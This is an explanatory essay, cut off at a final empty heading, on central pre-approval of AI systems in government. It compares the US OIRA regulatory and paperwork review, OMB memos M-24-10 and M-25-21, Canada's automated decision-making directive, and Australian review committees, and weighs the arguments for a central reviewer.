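# Central pre-approval of AI systems: what it does to safety and speed

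## How OIRA review and paperwork clearance work

Under central pre-approval, a team must get approval from an outside office before going ahead with a proposal. Governments have begun to apply such rules to artificial intelligence, requiring a central office's approval before an agency, or in some cases the public, may use a system. The question is whether this reduces harm or mainly delays useful systems and moves the risk to places nobody reviews.

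Rules for approving AI are only a few years old, so most of the evidence has to come from similar, older arrangements. The United States has run two for more than forty years, one for draft federal regulations and one for government forms and surveys. In both, the sponsor (whoever wants to issue the rule or use the system) is a federal agency. The reviewer (the central office that approves, changes or refuses what the sponsor submits) is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). It belongs to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which also reviews agencies' budget requests. OIRA is small, with 55 full-time posts in 2023 and an estimated 58 in 2025, down from 90 in 1981 (Congressional Research Service, *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA)*, 2025).

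### A statute and an executive order

Congress created OIRA in the Paperwork Reduction Act (PRA) of 1980, after a federal commission made 770 recommendations for cutting the burden of government forms. The act gave OIRA power only over forms and other requests for information. President Reagan extended review to the rest of a regulation through Executive Order 12291, which he signed less than a month after taking office in 1981. The order required most agencies to send every draft rule to OMB before publication and, where the law allowed, to regulate only if the benefits to society outweighed the costs.

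Nixon, Ford and Carter each tried some form of White House review before Reagan did, according to the 2011 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking*. Carter's reviewers filed public comments after an agency had published its proposal, while Reagan's worked before publication and did not have to disclose what they had asked for. OIRA reviewed nearly 2,800 rules in the first year of Reagan's system.

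President Clinton replaced Reagan's order with *Executive Order 12866* (1993), which still governs the process. It limits review to "significant" rules, sets deadlines, and requires some disclosure. A rule's benefits need only "justify" its costs. The number of rules reviewed each year fell from 2,000–3,000 to 500–700.

Regulatory review rests on an executive order, which a president can rewrite alone, while paperwork clearance rests on a statute, the Paperwork Reduction Act (PRA), which only Congress can change. The PRA forbids agencies to collect information without OMB's approval. Clinton's order on regulatory review contains no such veto, so an agency may in principle publish a rule that OIRA has sent back, and nobody can go to court to enforce the order. But agencies "very rarely" publish such rules, according to the 2011 Congressional Research Service report, so it is fair to count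 regulatory review as pre-approval.

### One draft rule

On August 20, 2026, OIRA received a proposed rule from the Department of Homeland Security on fees for Optional Practical Training, the program that lets foreign students work temporarily in the United States. OIRA's public log, *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review*, lists the rule's title, agency, stage and date of receipt, and marks it as economically significant. The log does not include the draft, so outsiders can ask for a meeting about the rule but can't read it.

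The process starts earlier, with a list. Each agency tells OIRA which rules it is planning and marks those it considers significant. OIRA then has ten working days to add a rule that the agency left unmarked, and it may waive review of one that the agency marked. A rule is significant if it is likely to do any of four things:

- affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or materially harm a sector of it, jobs, the environment, public health or safety, or state and local governments;
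- conflict with what another agency is doing;
- materially change the budgetary impact of entitlements, grants, user fees or loan programs;
- raise "novel legal or policy issues".

The last test is elastic, and the reviewer decides how far it stretches. Clark (2025), in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, written as OIRA's acting administrator, warned agencies not to assume that OIRA would accept their own label. (The 2025 Congressional Research Service report quotes a version of the first test with a $200 million threshold. Clark's guidance, a month older, uses $100 million.)

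For a significant rule, the agency submits the draft text, an explanation of why the rule is necessary, and an assessment of its costs and benefits. If the rule crosses the $100 million threshold, the agency must also quantify the costs and benefits as far as it can, assess the main alternatives, and explain why it prefers its own choice. The agency proposing the rule therefore writes the evidence that OIRA uses to judge it.

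The OIRA analyst who deals with that agency, called a desk officer, sends the package to other agencies with a stake in the subject, White House policy councils and legal offices. They check that it is consistent with the President's priorities, complies with statute, and has a coherent analysis. Only the last of these bears directly on whether the rule will do more good than harm, so a review can work as designed and still change a rule for reasons unrelated to safety. OIRA passes the comments back to the agency, which answers them or revises the package, and this continues until the two sides agree.

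Companies, advocacy groups and private citizens may ask to meet OIRA during its review. Under the White House's 1993 order, only the administrator or a designee may meet them, and OIRA must invite the sponsoring agency and record the date, subject and participants' names in a public log. Officials listen and may ask questions, but they do not reveal what is in the draft. These precautions respond to critics in the early 1980s who suspected that businesses were using OIRA as a back channel to seek relief from regulation.

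OIRA has 90 calendar days from submission to review a draft rule, or 45 if it has already reviewed the same information and nothing material has changed. For notices that come before a formal proposal, it has ten working days. OMB's director can extend a review once, by up to 30 days. The agency's head can also request an extension, on which the order sets no limit. If the period ends and OIRA has not returned the draft, the order allows the agency to publish it.

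In practice, the 90-day deadline is flexible. Agency officials have said that OIRA has asked them to withdraw a rule and resubmit it, which restarts the count. The count also excludes time spent sharing drafts informally with OIRA before submission. Clark acknowledged that some reviews take longer than 90 days, though many finish well before then. For the training-fee rule, day 90 fell on November 18, 2026. OMB's October 2025 memo, *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, set a presumptive maximum of 28 days for reviewing rules that remove regulation, and 14 days for repeals of rules that an agency considers unlawful on their face.

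A review normally ends in one of four ways. OIRA clears the draft unchanged, clears it with changes, or returns it to the agency for reconsideration with a written explanation; or the agency withdraws it. The 2011 Congressional Research Service report gives the share of each outcome for every year from 1994 to 2010. The first and last years, and the most unusual one, look like this (in percent; a few rules fall into other categories):

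| Year | Cleared unchanged | Cleared with changes | Withdrawn | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 53.4 | 37.3 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| 2001 | 28.1 | 45.6 | 22.0 | 2.6 |
| 2010 | 14.1 | 78.7 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

OIRA rarely refuses a rule outright, returning fewer than one in a hundred in every year except 2001. This doesn't show that review has little effect, because an agency that expects a return can withdraw the rule first or accept the changes. OIRA's database codes a rule as changed if anything in it changed during review, however small the change and whoever suggested it, so the 78.7 percent is not a count of mistakes that OIRA caught. The 2001 spike in withdrawals reflects an instruction from the incoming Bush administration to pull back rules that were still in the pipeline.

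An agency that disagrees with a return can object in writing, and its head can take the dispute to the President, or to the Vice President acting at the President's request. After a review ends, the agency cannot make substantive changes to the text before publication. A proposed rule is then open for public comment, usually for at least 60 days. If the final version is still significant, it goes back to OIRA for a second review.

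After publication, the agency must identify the substantive changes made during review and say which of them OIRA suggested. The 1993 order also requires OIRA to release all documents it exchanged with the agency. Under Clark's guidance, however, OIRA will provide only the agency's original draft and the correspondence between senior officials, on request, and treats the rest as confidential deliberation. Anyone trying to measure OIRA's contribution therefore has to work from an incomplete record.

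Until 2025 none of this applied to the independent regulatory agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Trade Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress had set up to be partly independent of the President. President Trump ended the exemption in February 2025 with the White House's *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), except for the Federal Reserve's conduct of monetary policy. This considerably expanded OIRA's reach without any increase in its staff.

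### One form

OIRA handles many more paperwork requests than rules. It can have more than 1,000 requests under review at one time and more than 10,000 approvals in force.

The PRA applies when an agency puts identical questions to ten or more people, in any format, or imposes identical reporting or recordkeeping requirements on them. *Paperwork Reduction Act*, by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies work), reproduces the legal definition. Federal employees do not count toward the ten unless the answers are for general statistics. The law applies even when answering is voluntary. The threshold does not depend on how sensitive the questions are or how long they take to answer, so a short satisfaction survey falls under the same law as a long compliance form. Criminal matters, investigations of particular people and intelligence work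 are exempt.

The agency first reviews the form internally. It then publishes a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and takes public comments for 60 days on questions such as whether the form is necessary (Congressional Research Service, 2021). It considers the comments, finishes its supporting documents and sends the package to OMB. On or before that day, it publishes a second notice, which gives the public 30 more days to comment, this time to OIRA. OMB has 60 days from receipt to decide.

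Those two comment periods alone take three months. OIRA's own handbook for agencies, *A guide to the Paperwork Reduction Act*, reports that most agencies allow six to nine months for the whole process. (A form that is part of a new regulation follows a different track, which runs alongside the rulemaking.)

The desk officer checks whether the agency needs the information to do its job and can use it. The agency must also show that it has taken reasonable steps to keep the burden low and to avoid asking for information it could get elsewhere. OMB will generally refuse a form that people must file more often than quarterly, or that gives them less than 30 days to reply, unless the agency can justify the exception. OIRA can disapprove a form or insist on changes, but it approves the vast majority.

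An approved form carries a control number, and the approval lasts at most three years. To keep using the form after that, the agency must repeat public comment and review. If OMB does not act within its 60 days, the agency can still demand a control number, valid for one year. ACUS notes that independent regulatory agencies may override a disapproval by majority vote.

The act protects people from penalties for ignoring a form that lacks a valid number, but courts have rejected nearly every attempt to rely on that protection. The only successful uses ACUS found were in two prosecutions of people who had mined on Forest Service land without filing the required plan.

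Agencies can ask for emergency clearance. Under the eCFR's *Emergency processing*, the agency must certify in writing that it needs the information before the normal review periods would end, that the information is essential to its mission, and that it cannot reasonably use the normal process, for instance because waiting would probably harm the public or because something unforeseen has happened. The approval lasts at most six months. The Mine Safety and Health Administration's staff guidance, *Is there any way to speed up the PRA clearance request process?*, rules out failure to plan and avoiding embarrassment as reasons for an emergency request.

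### How far the likeness with AI goes

Approval of an AI system follows similar steps. Someone first decides whether the system needs approval. Current US federal policy uses the term "high-impact AI" for this purpose, much as OIRA review uses "significant" for rules. The sponsor then describes the system's purpose, expected benefits and risks. The reviewer asks questions, and the system goes ahead unchanged, with changes, or not at all. As with rules, sponsors have reason to keep a system out of the category that needs approval, and a small office has to decide what deserves its time.

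OIRA review and AI pre-approval are least alike after approval. The text that OIRA cleared is what binds the public, and it stays the same until the agency starts a new rulemaking. Within weeks of an AI system's approval, its developer may retrain it, a supplier may replace the underlying model, or staff may put it to a use that nobody described to the reviewer. Even an unaltered system will receive inputs that nobody tested.

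Forms are a little more like AI systems because they get revised. Under the PRA, an agency needs clearance for changes too, and OIRA may insist that it stop using a version that was never cleared, according to *A guide to the Paperwork Reduction Act*. The same rule for AI would require a new submission for every material update. Without that rule, the approval would soon describe a system that no longer exists. The record of OIRA and the PRA probably understates this difficulty either way. The three-year expiry is the only feature of either process that deals with the passage of time, and three years is a long interval for software.

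A second difference is that an AI reviewer guards against possible new hazards, whereas OIRA often decides whether protections against existing hazards can proceed. In 1985 five House committee chairmen supported a lawsuit over the Labor Department's decision, reportedly at OMB's urging, not to pursue a proposed standard on exposure to ethylene oxide, a hospital sterilizing chemical suspected of causing cancer. Wrongly blocking such a standard leaves workers exposed to the chemical. Paperwork clearance is even further removed from safety, because it exists to prevent wasted time and money. Evidence that either process works therefore has to specify what the process achieved.

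The evidence available to reviewers also differs, and it may be better for AI systems than for regulations. OIRA's economists can't test a regulation in a lab, so they mostly argue over forecasts that the sponsoring agency prepared. Reviewers of an AI system can test it directly if they have the access and the technical staff.

OIRA reviews the government's own actions. The agency proposing an action and the office reviewing it both answer to the President, who can settle disputes between them. This makes OIRA review a good precedent for approving AI that agencies want to use, but a poor one for approving products that private companies sell to the public, which some schemes also cover. A company may know far more about its system than the reviewer does, and it loses money every month it waits. It can also sue or launch in another country first. Drug approval is a closer precedent for those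 products than OIRA review.

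## How governments approve AI systems for official use

Each US agency approves the AI systems it uses. OMB writes the rules for those systems and receives reports on them, but no White House office reviews them the way OIRA reviews agencies' draft regulations. In Canada, a committee of cabinet ministers must approve the riskiest systems, while Australia relies on expert advisory committees.

### The two OMB memos

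The Biden administration set out its rules in March 2024 in OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, usually called M-24-10. It required agencies to appoint a Chief AI Officer within 60 days, write AI strategies, list their uses of AI every year and manage the risks of those uses.

On April 3, 2025, the Trump administration replaced the previous memo on federal AI use with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21. The new memo merged two categories, AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects their safety, into one called high-impact AI, as Mondaq's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains.

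The change left most of the earlier arrangements in place, including the Chief AI Officers, the yearly inventory and a set of minimum safeguards. Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, treats both memos as "intermediate instruments", meaning tools that turn broad principles into structures and procedures agencies can act on.

The tone did change. M-25-21 directs agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks". Chief AI Officers decide when a system may skip the safeguards, and the White House now describes them as "change agents and AI advocates", according to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology.

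M-25-21 covers almost the whole executive branch, including the independent regulatory agencies. It leaves out national security systems and most research, and its safeguards for high-impact AI do not apply to the intelligence agencies.

### A benefits tool under M-25-21

Suppose a disability benefits agency wants to use a model to read claimants' files and estimate whether each person still qualifies. Staff will make the final decision, but they will rely heavily on the estimate.

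The agency first has to decide whether the tool is high-impact. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety, including their access to important government services. This applies even if a human makes the final decision. M-25-21 also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including deciding whether someone stays eligible for benefits.

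An agency can rebut the presumption by having an official write to the Chief AI Officer explaining why the tool does not meet the definition, and by publishing a summary of the reasoning. OMB can ask to see the determination, but the agency doesn't have to wait for OMB to agree. The Chief AI Officer can reverse the decision at any time.

This leaves room for interpretation. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Hiring and pre-employment screening are both on M-25-21's list, so OPM's view holds only if the AI's output is not a principal basis for the hiring decision. That argument would be hard to make for the benefits tool, because staff will rely on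 its estimate.

Next, the agency has to test the tool before deployment in a way that reflects what will happen in real use, and prepare a plan for reducing the risks. If a vendor built the model and won't share its code or data, the agency can query the model and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and collect the results.

The agency also writes an impact assessment. For the benefits tool it would cover:

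- what the tool is for, and how much better it should work than the current process;
- whether the data are good enough, including what they contain about groups that anti-discrimination law protects;
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and how the agency will reduce the bad ones;
- costs and expected savings;
- when the agency will reassess the tool, and what it will do after a major change.

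The section on possible effects must consider the consequences of *not* using AI as well as of using it. If the current process makes claimants wait for months, that counts in the tool's favor.

Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the tool then reviews the assessment and points out concerns or gaps. The reviewer's comments go into the file, and the official who will accept the risk must receive them. That official makes the decision and signs it, and the reviewer has no power to refuse approval.

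M-25-21 calls for the official who approves an AI system to sit at "the lowest appropriate level", with training and accountability for the choice. It does not require that official to come from outside the program that wants the tool, so the head of a benefits program could in principle approve the program's own system after reading a colleague's objections. This falls short of central pre-approval unless the agency adds a stricter step.

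After the signature, the agency must monitor the tool, train the staff who use it, maintain human oversight and, where appropriate, give claimants a timely human review and a chance to appeal. If the tool stops meeting the minimum practices, the agency must safely discontinue it. It must also plan to reassess the tool after a "significant modification", meaning a change to the system or its use that makes the earlier evaluation misleading. This partly addresses the problem that software changes after approval, although the agency itself judges when a change is significant.

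Finally, the agency adds the tool to its AI inventory. Agencies other than the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must update their inventories at least once a year, submit them to OMB and post them publicly. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to list every high-impact use individually. Because the inventory is annual, the tool could be influencing decisions on claims for months before OMB sees an entry for it.

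M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that their high-impact systems followed these practices. It sets no minimum or maximum time for approving any one system, whereas OIRA has 90 days to review a draft rule.

### Waivers and pilots

If the agency cannot meet one of the requirements, for example because it has no workable way to let claimants give feedback on the tool, it can ask its Chief AI Officer for a waiver. A waiver is formal permission to go without one or more of the safeguards.

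To waive a requirement, the Chief AI Officer must make a written determination based on a risk assessment of the specific system and its setting. The officer must find either that meeting the requirement would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or that it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground is broader because it doesn't require showing that the system is safe without the safeguard. Inconvenience alone shouldn't qualify, but the agency decides which operations are critical and which impediments are unacceptable.

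Chief AI Officers cannot delegate the power to grant waivers. They must recertify each waiver every year, reconsider it if conditions change significantly, and report it to OMB, with the evidence, within 30 days of granting it. The agency also publishes a summary. OMB may therefore learn about a waiver much sooner than it learns about the system itself, but the waiver takes effect without OMB's consent.

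Pilot programs get a broader exemption. The benefits agency could run its tool on a few hundred files without completing the full set of safeguards if it meets four conditions:

- the pilot is limited in scale and duration;
- the Chief AI Officer certifies that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally;
- people who may interact with the AI can opt in or out, where that is possible;
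- the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

M-25-21 does not define "limited" with a number. A hundred claims over a month would surely count as a pilot, but the Chief AI Officer decides whether 20,000 claims over a year would.

M-25-21 comes closest to central pre-approval with waivers and pilots, which a named official, usually outside the team, must approve in advance. That official is also responsible for promoting AI adoption across the agency.

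### What agencies add for themselves

M-25-21 sets minimum requirements, and agencies add their own procedures. Each of the 24 largest agencies must have an AI governance board, chaired at deputy-secretary level with the Chief AI Officer as vice-chair. Its members include officials responsible for cybersecurity, budget, law, privacy and civil rights. The board must coordinate and govern the agency's use of AI, but M-25-21 does not require it to vote on individual systems. An agency can therefore require board approval for every high-impact proposal or use the board mainly to set policy.

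The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) both have to follow the memo's rules, but the rules place much heavier demands on DHS. Much of what DHS does is on the memo's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, including assessing the risk posed by people seeking to enter the country, identifying criminal suspects and using biometrics in public places. GSA has fewer such uses, though controlling access to government buildings is one.

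OMB chairs a council of Chief AI Officers, where agencies share templates and methods. OMB also receives a compliance plan from each agency every two years and can ask for evidence that high-impact systems follow the minimum practices. None of this lets it approve or reject a system, but its role in agencies' budgets gives it informal leverage.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government requires higher-level approval for riskier AI systems. This rule is in the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, issued by the Treasury Board of Canada, a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees government spending and management. The directive took effect in April 2019, and departments had to comply by April 2020.

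The directive applies when a department uses an automated system to make an administrative decision about a client, or an assessment related to one, whether the system assists human judgment or replaces it. This scope may be broader than that of the American rules. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a machine-learning model that ranks a backlog of recalculations in Employment Insurance, the country's unemployment benefit, so that officers deal first with the cases that matter most to claimants or to the program. An American agency could argue that a ranking like this is not a principal basis for any decision and so falls outside the high-impact category.

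The department assigns each system in scope an impact level from I to IV by filling in an online questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Level I decisions have little or no effect, and any effect is brief and easy to reverse. Level IV decisions tend to have irreversible and permanent effects.

The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. If a department earns at least 80 percent of the safeguard points, the tool cuts the risk score by 15 percent. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, sets the level. Scores up to 25 percent are Level I, up to 50 percent Level II, and up to 75 percent Level III, and higher scores are Level IV.

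A system with 95 risk points scores 56 percent, which makes it Level III. With strong safeguards, its score falls to about 81 points, or 48 percent, which makes it Level II. A system needs about 129 points to reach Level IV without the safeguards discount and about 152 with it. Departments therefore have a reason to add safeguards, which can spare them a higher level of approval, but they also have a reason to score their own safeguards generously.

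A department that doesn't know the answer to a question has to select the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for the safeguard questions, but for the risk questions it means that a department that knows less about its system can end up with a lower risk score.

The level determines who has to approve the system. Level III systems need approval from the deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant. Level IV systems need approval from the Treasury Board itself, so the department cannot put them into use on its own. The 2023 version of the directive required no approval for Levels I and II. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program should approve those systems. It also proposed that, before launch, departments should send the Secretariat a summary of how each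 system meets the directive, which the Secretariat would not have to approve.

Canadian officials had considered a more central design. Under the government's draft guidance on the directive, *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, every system at Level II or above would have gone to a government-wide architecture review board, and Level IV systems would have needed Treasury Board approval as well. The 2023 directive requires approval from outside the department only for Level IV.

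Requirements for human involvement and peer review also rise with the level. At Levels I and II, a system may make decisions without direct human involvement, while at Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. Levels II to IV need peer review, with at least two experts for Level IV. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department commissioning the review contacts and selects the reviewers. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch, so outsiders have something to check. In the United States, the independent reviewer works inside the agency, and M-25-21 does not require the agency to publish the reviewer's comments.

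Departments complete the questionnaire when design starts and again before launch, and publish the second version. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, they need a new assessment if they later modify the system significantly. The Secretariat's chief information officer oversees compliance and helps departments with the questions, but does not approve the answers.

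### What the Canadian record contains

The process has handled few systems. By August 2024 departments had published 22 assessments, about five a year since compliance became mandatory, according to research by the nonprofit World Privacy Forum cited by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada alone had published seven by December 2023, according to its *CIMM* (2023).

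The government uses far more AI than that. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the first federal AI register, which the government released in November 2025. The register lists 409 systems in 42 institutions, from early projects to tools in full operation. The paper found that 86 percent of them are for internal use. Many of these would fall outside a directive that covers only decisions about clients, so the gap between 22 and 409 shows how narrow the approval requirement is, not how many departments broke the rules. An unpublished internal review also concluded that the rules were too narrow, according to The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk 'damaging public trust'*.

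The number of assessments has probably risen since. *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, from a consultancy's Button Newsletter, reports that departments had until June 24, 2026 to bring systems they built or bought before June 24, 2025 into compliance with the directive. Neither the directive nor the questionnaire sets a deadline for the approving official, so Canada has no official standard for how long approval should take.

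An audit in Ontario, which has its own AI directive, offers rare evidence of whether officials follow up on what the paperwork contains. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, 2026) examined the province's first public-facing AI system of its kind, which uses facial recognition to verify people's identity when they register for online government services. The vendor's test reports had gaps that the ministry did not address, and the auditor recommended more testing for bias. This is one system in one province, but it illustrates a kind of failure that a signed form does not prevent.

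### Committees that advise

New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, and the Australian federal government each take an approach between American self-approval and Canada's ministerial vote. Each has an AI review committee that looks at high-risk projects from across government and advises the agency, which remains responsible for the decision. Because the committees see proposals from many agencies, they can notice problems that a single agency would miss, but they cannot stop an agency from going ahead.

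The table runs from the most central decision to the least.

| Scheme | Who decides | Does the decision bind? | What the center does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Level IV | Treasury Board | Yes, the system cannot launch without it | Approves or refuses |
| Canada, Level III | Deputy head of the department | Yes, within the department | Oversees compliance |
| Canada, Levels I and II | Nobody under the 2023 text; the assistant deputy minister under the 2024 proposals | Yes, where approval applies | Oversees compliance |
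| New South Wales and Australian federal committees | The agency, after advice | The committee's advice does not bind | Advises on high-risk projects |
| US waivers | The agency's Chief AI Officer | Yes, within the agency | OMB receives a report within 30 days |
| US pilots | The agency's Chief AI Officer | Yes, within the agency | OMB sets the conditions |
| US high-impact systems | The official who accepts the risk | Yes, but the independent reviewer's comments do not bind | OMB sets the rules and receives a yearly inventory |

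## The case for central review

Except at Canada's highest risk level, the agency that wants to use an AI system usually makes that decision itself. The arguments for moving the decision to a central office predate these systems. People who have run OIRA have defended White House review of regulations since the 1980s, and writers on government AI have recently made several of the same points. Most of those writers want common rules, better staffing or more coordination rather than a central veto.

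### Sponsors misjudge their own projects

An agency pursues a goal such as clean air or safe workplaces, while companies and households pay most of the cost of complying with its rules. Christopher DeMuth and Douglas Ginsburg, who had both headed OIRA under Reagan, argued in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1986 that such an agency will always want to spend "too much" on its goals. They thought regulation tended to be overcautious, making people spend more to avoid a risk than they would choose to. They proposed review by an office with "no program responsibilities" that answers only to the President. John Graham, who ran OIRA under George W. Bush, compared the job to reviewing budget requests. He thought regulatory costs needed the same restraint, even though they don't appear in the federal budget.

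Bagley and Revesz (2006), in *Centralized Oversight of the Regulatory State*, quote these passages to rebut them, arguing that agencies have at least as much reason to regulate too little as too much. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was reluctant to list new hazardous air pollutants, although each listing would have helped it justify a bigger budget. In the mid-1970s the federal auto safety agency, under pressure from Congress and the threat of lawsuits, turned from writing safety standards to recalling cars. The recalls had no known effect on safety, yet the agency's staff grew to more than 900, the most it had ever had.

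This is a good reply to the claim that agencies overregulate. It is a much weaker reply to the claim that a sponsor is a poor judge of its own project, and the AI version of the argument depends only on that second claim. A benefits office that buys a model to read claimants' files gets the savings and the shorter backlog, while the claimants bear the consequences of the model's errors. By the time anyone asks whether the model should go live, the office has probably picked a vendor, spent money and promised results.

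Sponsors may also fail to see the risk at all. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2023), a nonprofit that works on civil liberties and technology, warned OMB about this in its comments on the Biden administration's draft AI memo. It cited a study in which graduate-level computer scientists assessing an AI system's risks were poor at judging who might be harmed, how, and why. It also cited NASA's inspector general, who found that staff used their own definitions of AI when reporting it, so the agency could not track its AI accurately.

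The study of computer scientists can also be used against central review, because if trained people do badly at spotting risks, a central reviewer may too. The argument for central review therefore applies to AI only if the reviewer can run the system and examine the results.

### What other agencies know

Cass Sunstein, who headed OIRA from 2009 to 2012, makes a case for central review that doesn't assume agencies are overzealous. He calls the office an "information aggregator" in *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs* (2013). The Agriculture Department knows how another agency's rule will affect farmers, and the Energy Department knows what it will do to the power supply. OIRA's job is to get that knowledge, usually from career specialists, to the people drafting the rule. When a review drags on, he writes, the usual reason is that another agency's concern is still unresolved,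 and often everybody agrees that the rule is a good idea. He admits that his account is impressionistic and draws on his own time in the job.

Bagley and Revesz accept this part of the case, using lead as their example. People take in lead from smelters, peeling paint in public housing and, when they wrote, the past use of leaded gasoline. EPA has authority over smelters and fuel, while the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) deals with the housing. Neither is well placed to work out which combination of measures would cut exposure most cheaply, or whether the money would do more good spent on another pollutant. But they complain that the White House has done little of this coordination and a great deal of cost-cutting.

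The need for central review has probably grown since. Revesz (2024), who was then running OIRA, reports in *Managing Regulatory Review in the Biden Administration* that the President's executive office had seven policy components in 1981 and fifteen by 2024, and that new laws increasingly give one task to several agencies.

This argument applies to AI largely unchanged. Agencies buy similar tools for similar jobs, so when one finds a flaw, the others benefit from knowing about it. AI tools can also have harmful side effects. HUD gave public housing authorities safety grants, and some spent them on surveillance cameras, many with facial recognition. The Center for Democracy & Technology reports that they used the cameras to catch tenants breaking their leases and evict them. HUD has since told authorities that such uses were not eligible for the grants. A reviewer who routinely asked about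 tenants' rights might have raised the problem before HUD paid out the money.

Sharing information doesn't require a veto, however. A good inventory and a habit of circulating proposals would supply much of what Sunstein describes. The veto gives agencies a reason to listen to each other. Under OIRA review, a disagreement that staff can't settle goes to more senior officials until someone decides it, whereas an agency can ignore comments that are purely advisory.

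### Scarce experts and uneven protection

The federal government is short of people who can evaluate AI. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, describes the shortage in *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026). The Biden administration recruited at least 200 experts, but many were still on probation, and so easy to dismiss, when the government shed 317,000 workers in 2025. It also lost some entire digital teams, including the AI Corps at Homeland Security. If only a few people in government can test a model properly, there is an obvious case for putting them where every agency can use their expertise.

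In *A Structural Solution to Mitigating Artificial Intelligence Bias in Administrative Agencies*, Gavoor and Teperdjian (2021) proposed that the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the President on science, set policy for agencies' use of AI, and that OIRA oversee its quality. They preferred this to a new AI oversight board, which they thought would duplicate existing government offices. A president could set up their arrangement by executive order.

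Their plan would require OIRA to hire data scientists, computer scientists and engineers, as they acknowledge. Pooling expertise works for regulations because benefit-cost analysis applies to nearly all of them. Revesz points out that OIRA's general guidance on that method lets agencies concentrate on their own subjects. OIRA has no comparable pool of AI testers to share with agencies.

Some expertise is hard to centralize. The Department of Veterans Affairs uses a program called REACH VET to identify veterans at raised risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. The model explicitly includes race. A central team could measure how including race changes who gets flagged, but deciding how many false alarms are worth one more correct warning requires people who know the patients and the clinics.

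The shortage also leads to unequal treatment. People wrongly flagged by a model have the same interest in a careful check and an appeal, whichever agency runs it. Langevin fears that well-staffed agencies will provide these and weaker ones won't. Homeland Security has a central AI structure and its own framework for identifying high-risk systems, while the small agency that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., was still developing its procedures. Some Chief AI Officers have dedicated staff, while others do the job alongside unrelated duties.

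Common rules haven't fixed this. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40 percent of the actions that key federal AI policies required. Nearly half of agencies had not published an inventory of their AI, although they demonstrably used machine learning.

Central review could also help when the law changes. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that the federal ban on sex discrimination in employment covers sexual orientation and gender identity. Gavoor and Teperdjian note that any federal AI system making decisions under that law would then need adjusting. A central office could require the change everywhere at once and check that it had been made.

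Langevin stops short of central approval. She thinks agencies should judge the risks of their own work, since a clinical tool and a policing tool can go wrong in very different ways. She wants them to follow a consistent process, including for granting waivers, and to have enough money and staff to run it. The Center for Democracy & Technology similarly asked for clearer guidance, a contact at OMB to help agencies classify their systems, regular checks on the accuracy of those classifications, and tighter rules on waivers. Supporting pre-approval also requires believing that a central reviewer would apply the standard more evenly than agencies do, and that the gain would be worth the wait.

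### A harder target for lobbyists

Capture happens when an agency's decisions come to serve an organized interest at the public's expense. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz argue in The Regulatory Review's *The Anti-Capture Justification for Regulatory Review* that a generalist reviewer is harder to capture than a specialized agency. A pesticide maker deals with the same few regulators for decades, so it can benefit from spending years cultivating them. The same effort at OIRA would win influence over an office that spends most of its time on other things.

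They add that OIRA hears from several agencies at once, and that benefit-cost analysis has professional norms and counts effects on everyone. In *Can Executive Review Help Prevent Capture?* (2013), they also point to the tradition of choosing OIRA's heads from universities rather than interest groups.

Livermore and Revesz offer the capture argument as a replacement for the older defenses, which they find unconvincing. They reject DeMuth and Ginsburg's defense of OIRA as a check on overzealous agencies because agencies also do too little. They doubt that OIRA gives the President much control either, since its career staff often supervise the work of his appointees. So the office's defenders disagree about why it is useful. Revesz had changed his view too. In 2006, he and Bagley argued that being in the White House did not protect OMB from the pressures on other agencies and might make those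 pressures worse. The capture argument is a theory about incentives and doesn't show whether OIRA has in fact resisted lobbying.

For AI, the theory requires a reviewer with a broad workload. An office that approved only AI systems would deal with the same model developers and contractors every month, and firms gain most from capturing a reviewer they deal with repeatedly. Giving the job to OIRA avoids this, though many of the engineers it would need to hire would probably come from the industry whose products they would test.

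### Work done before submission

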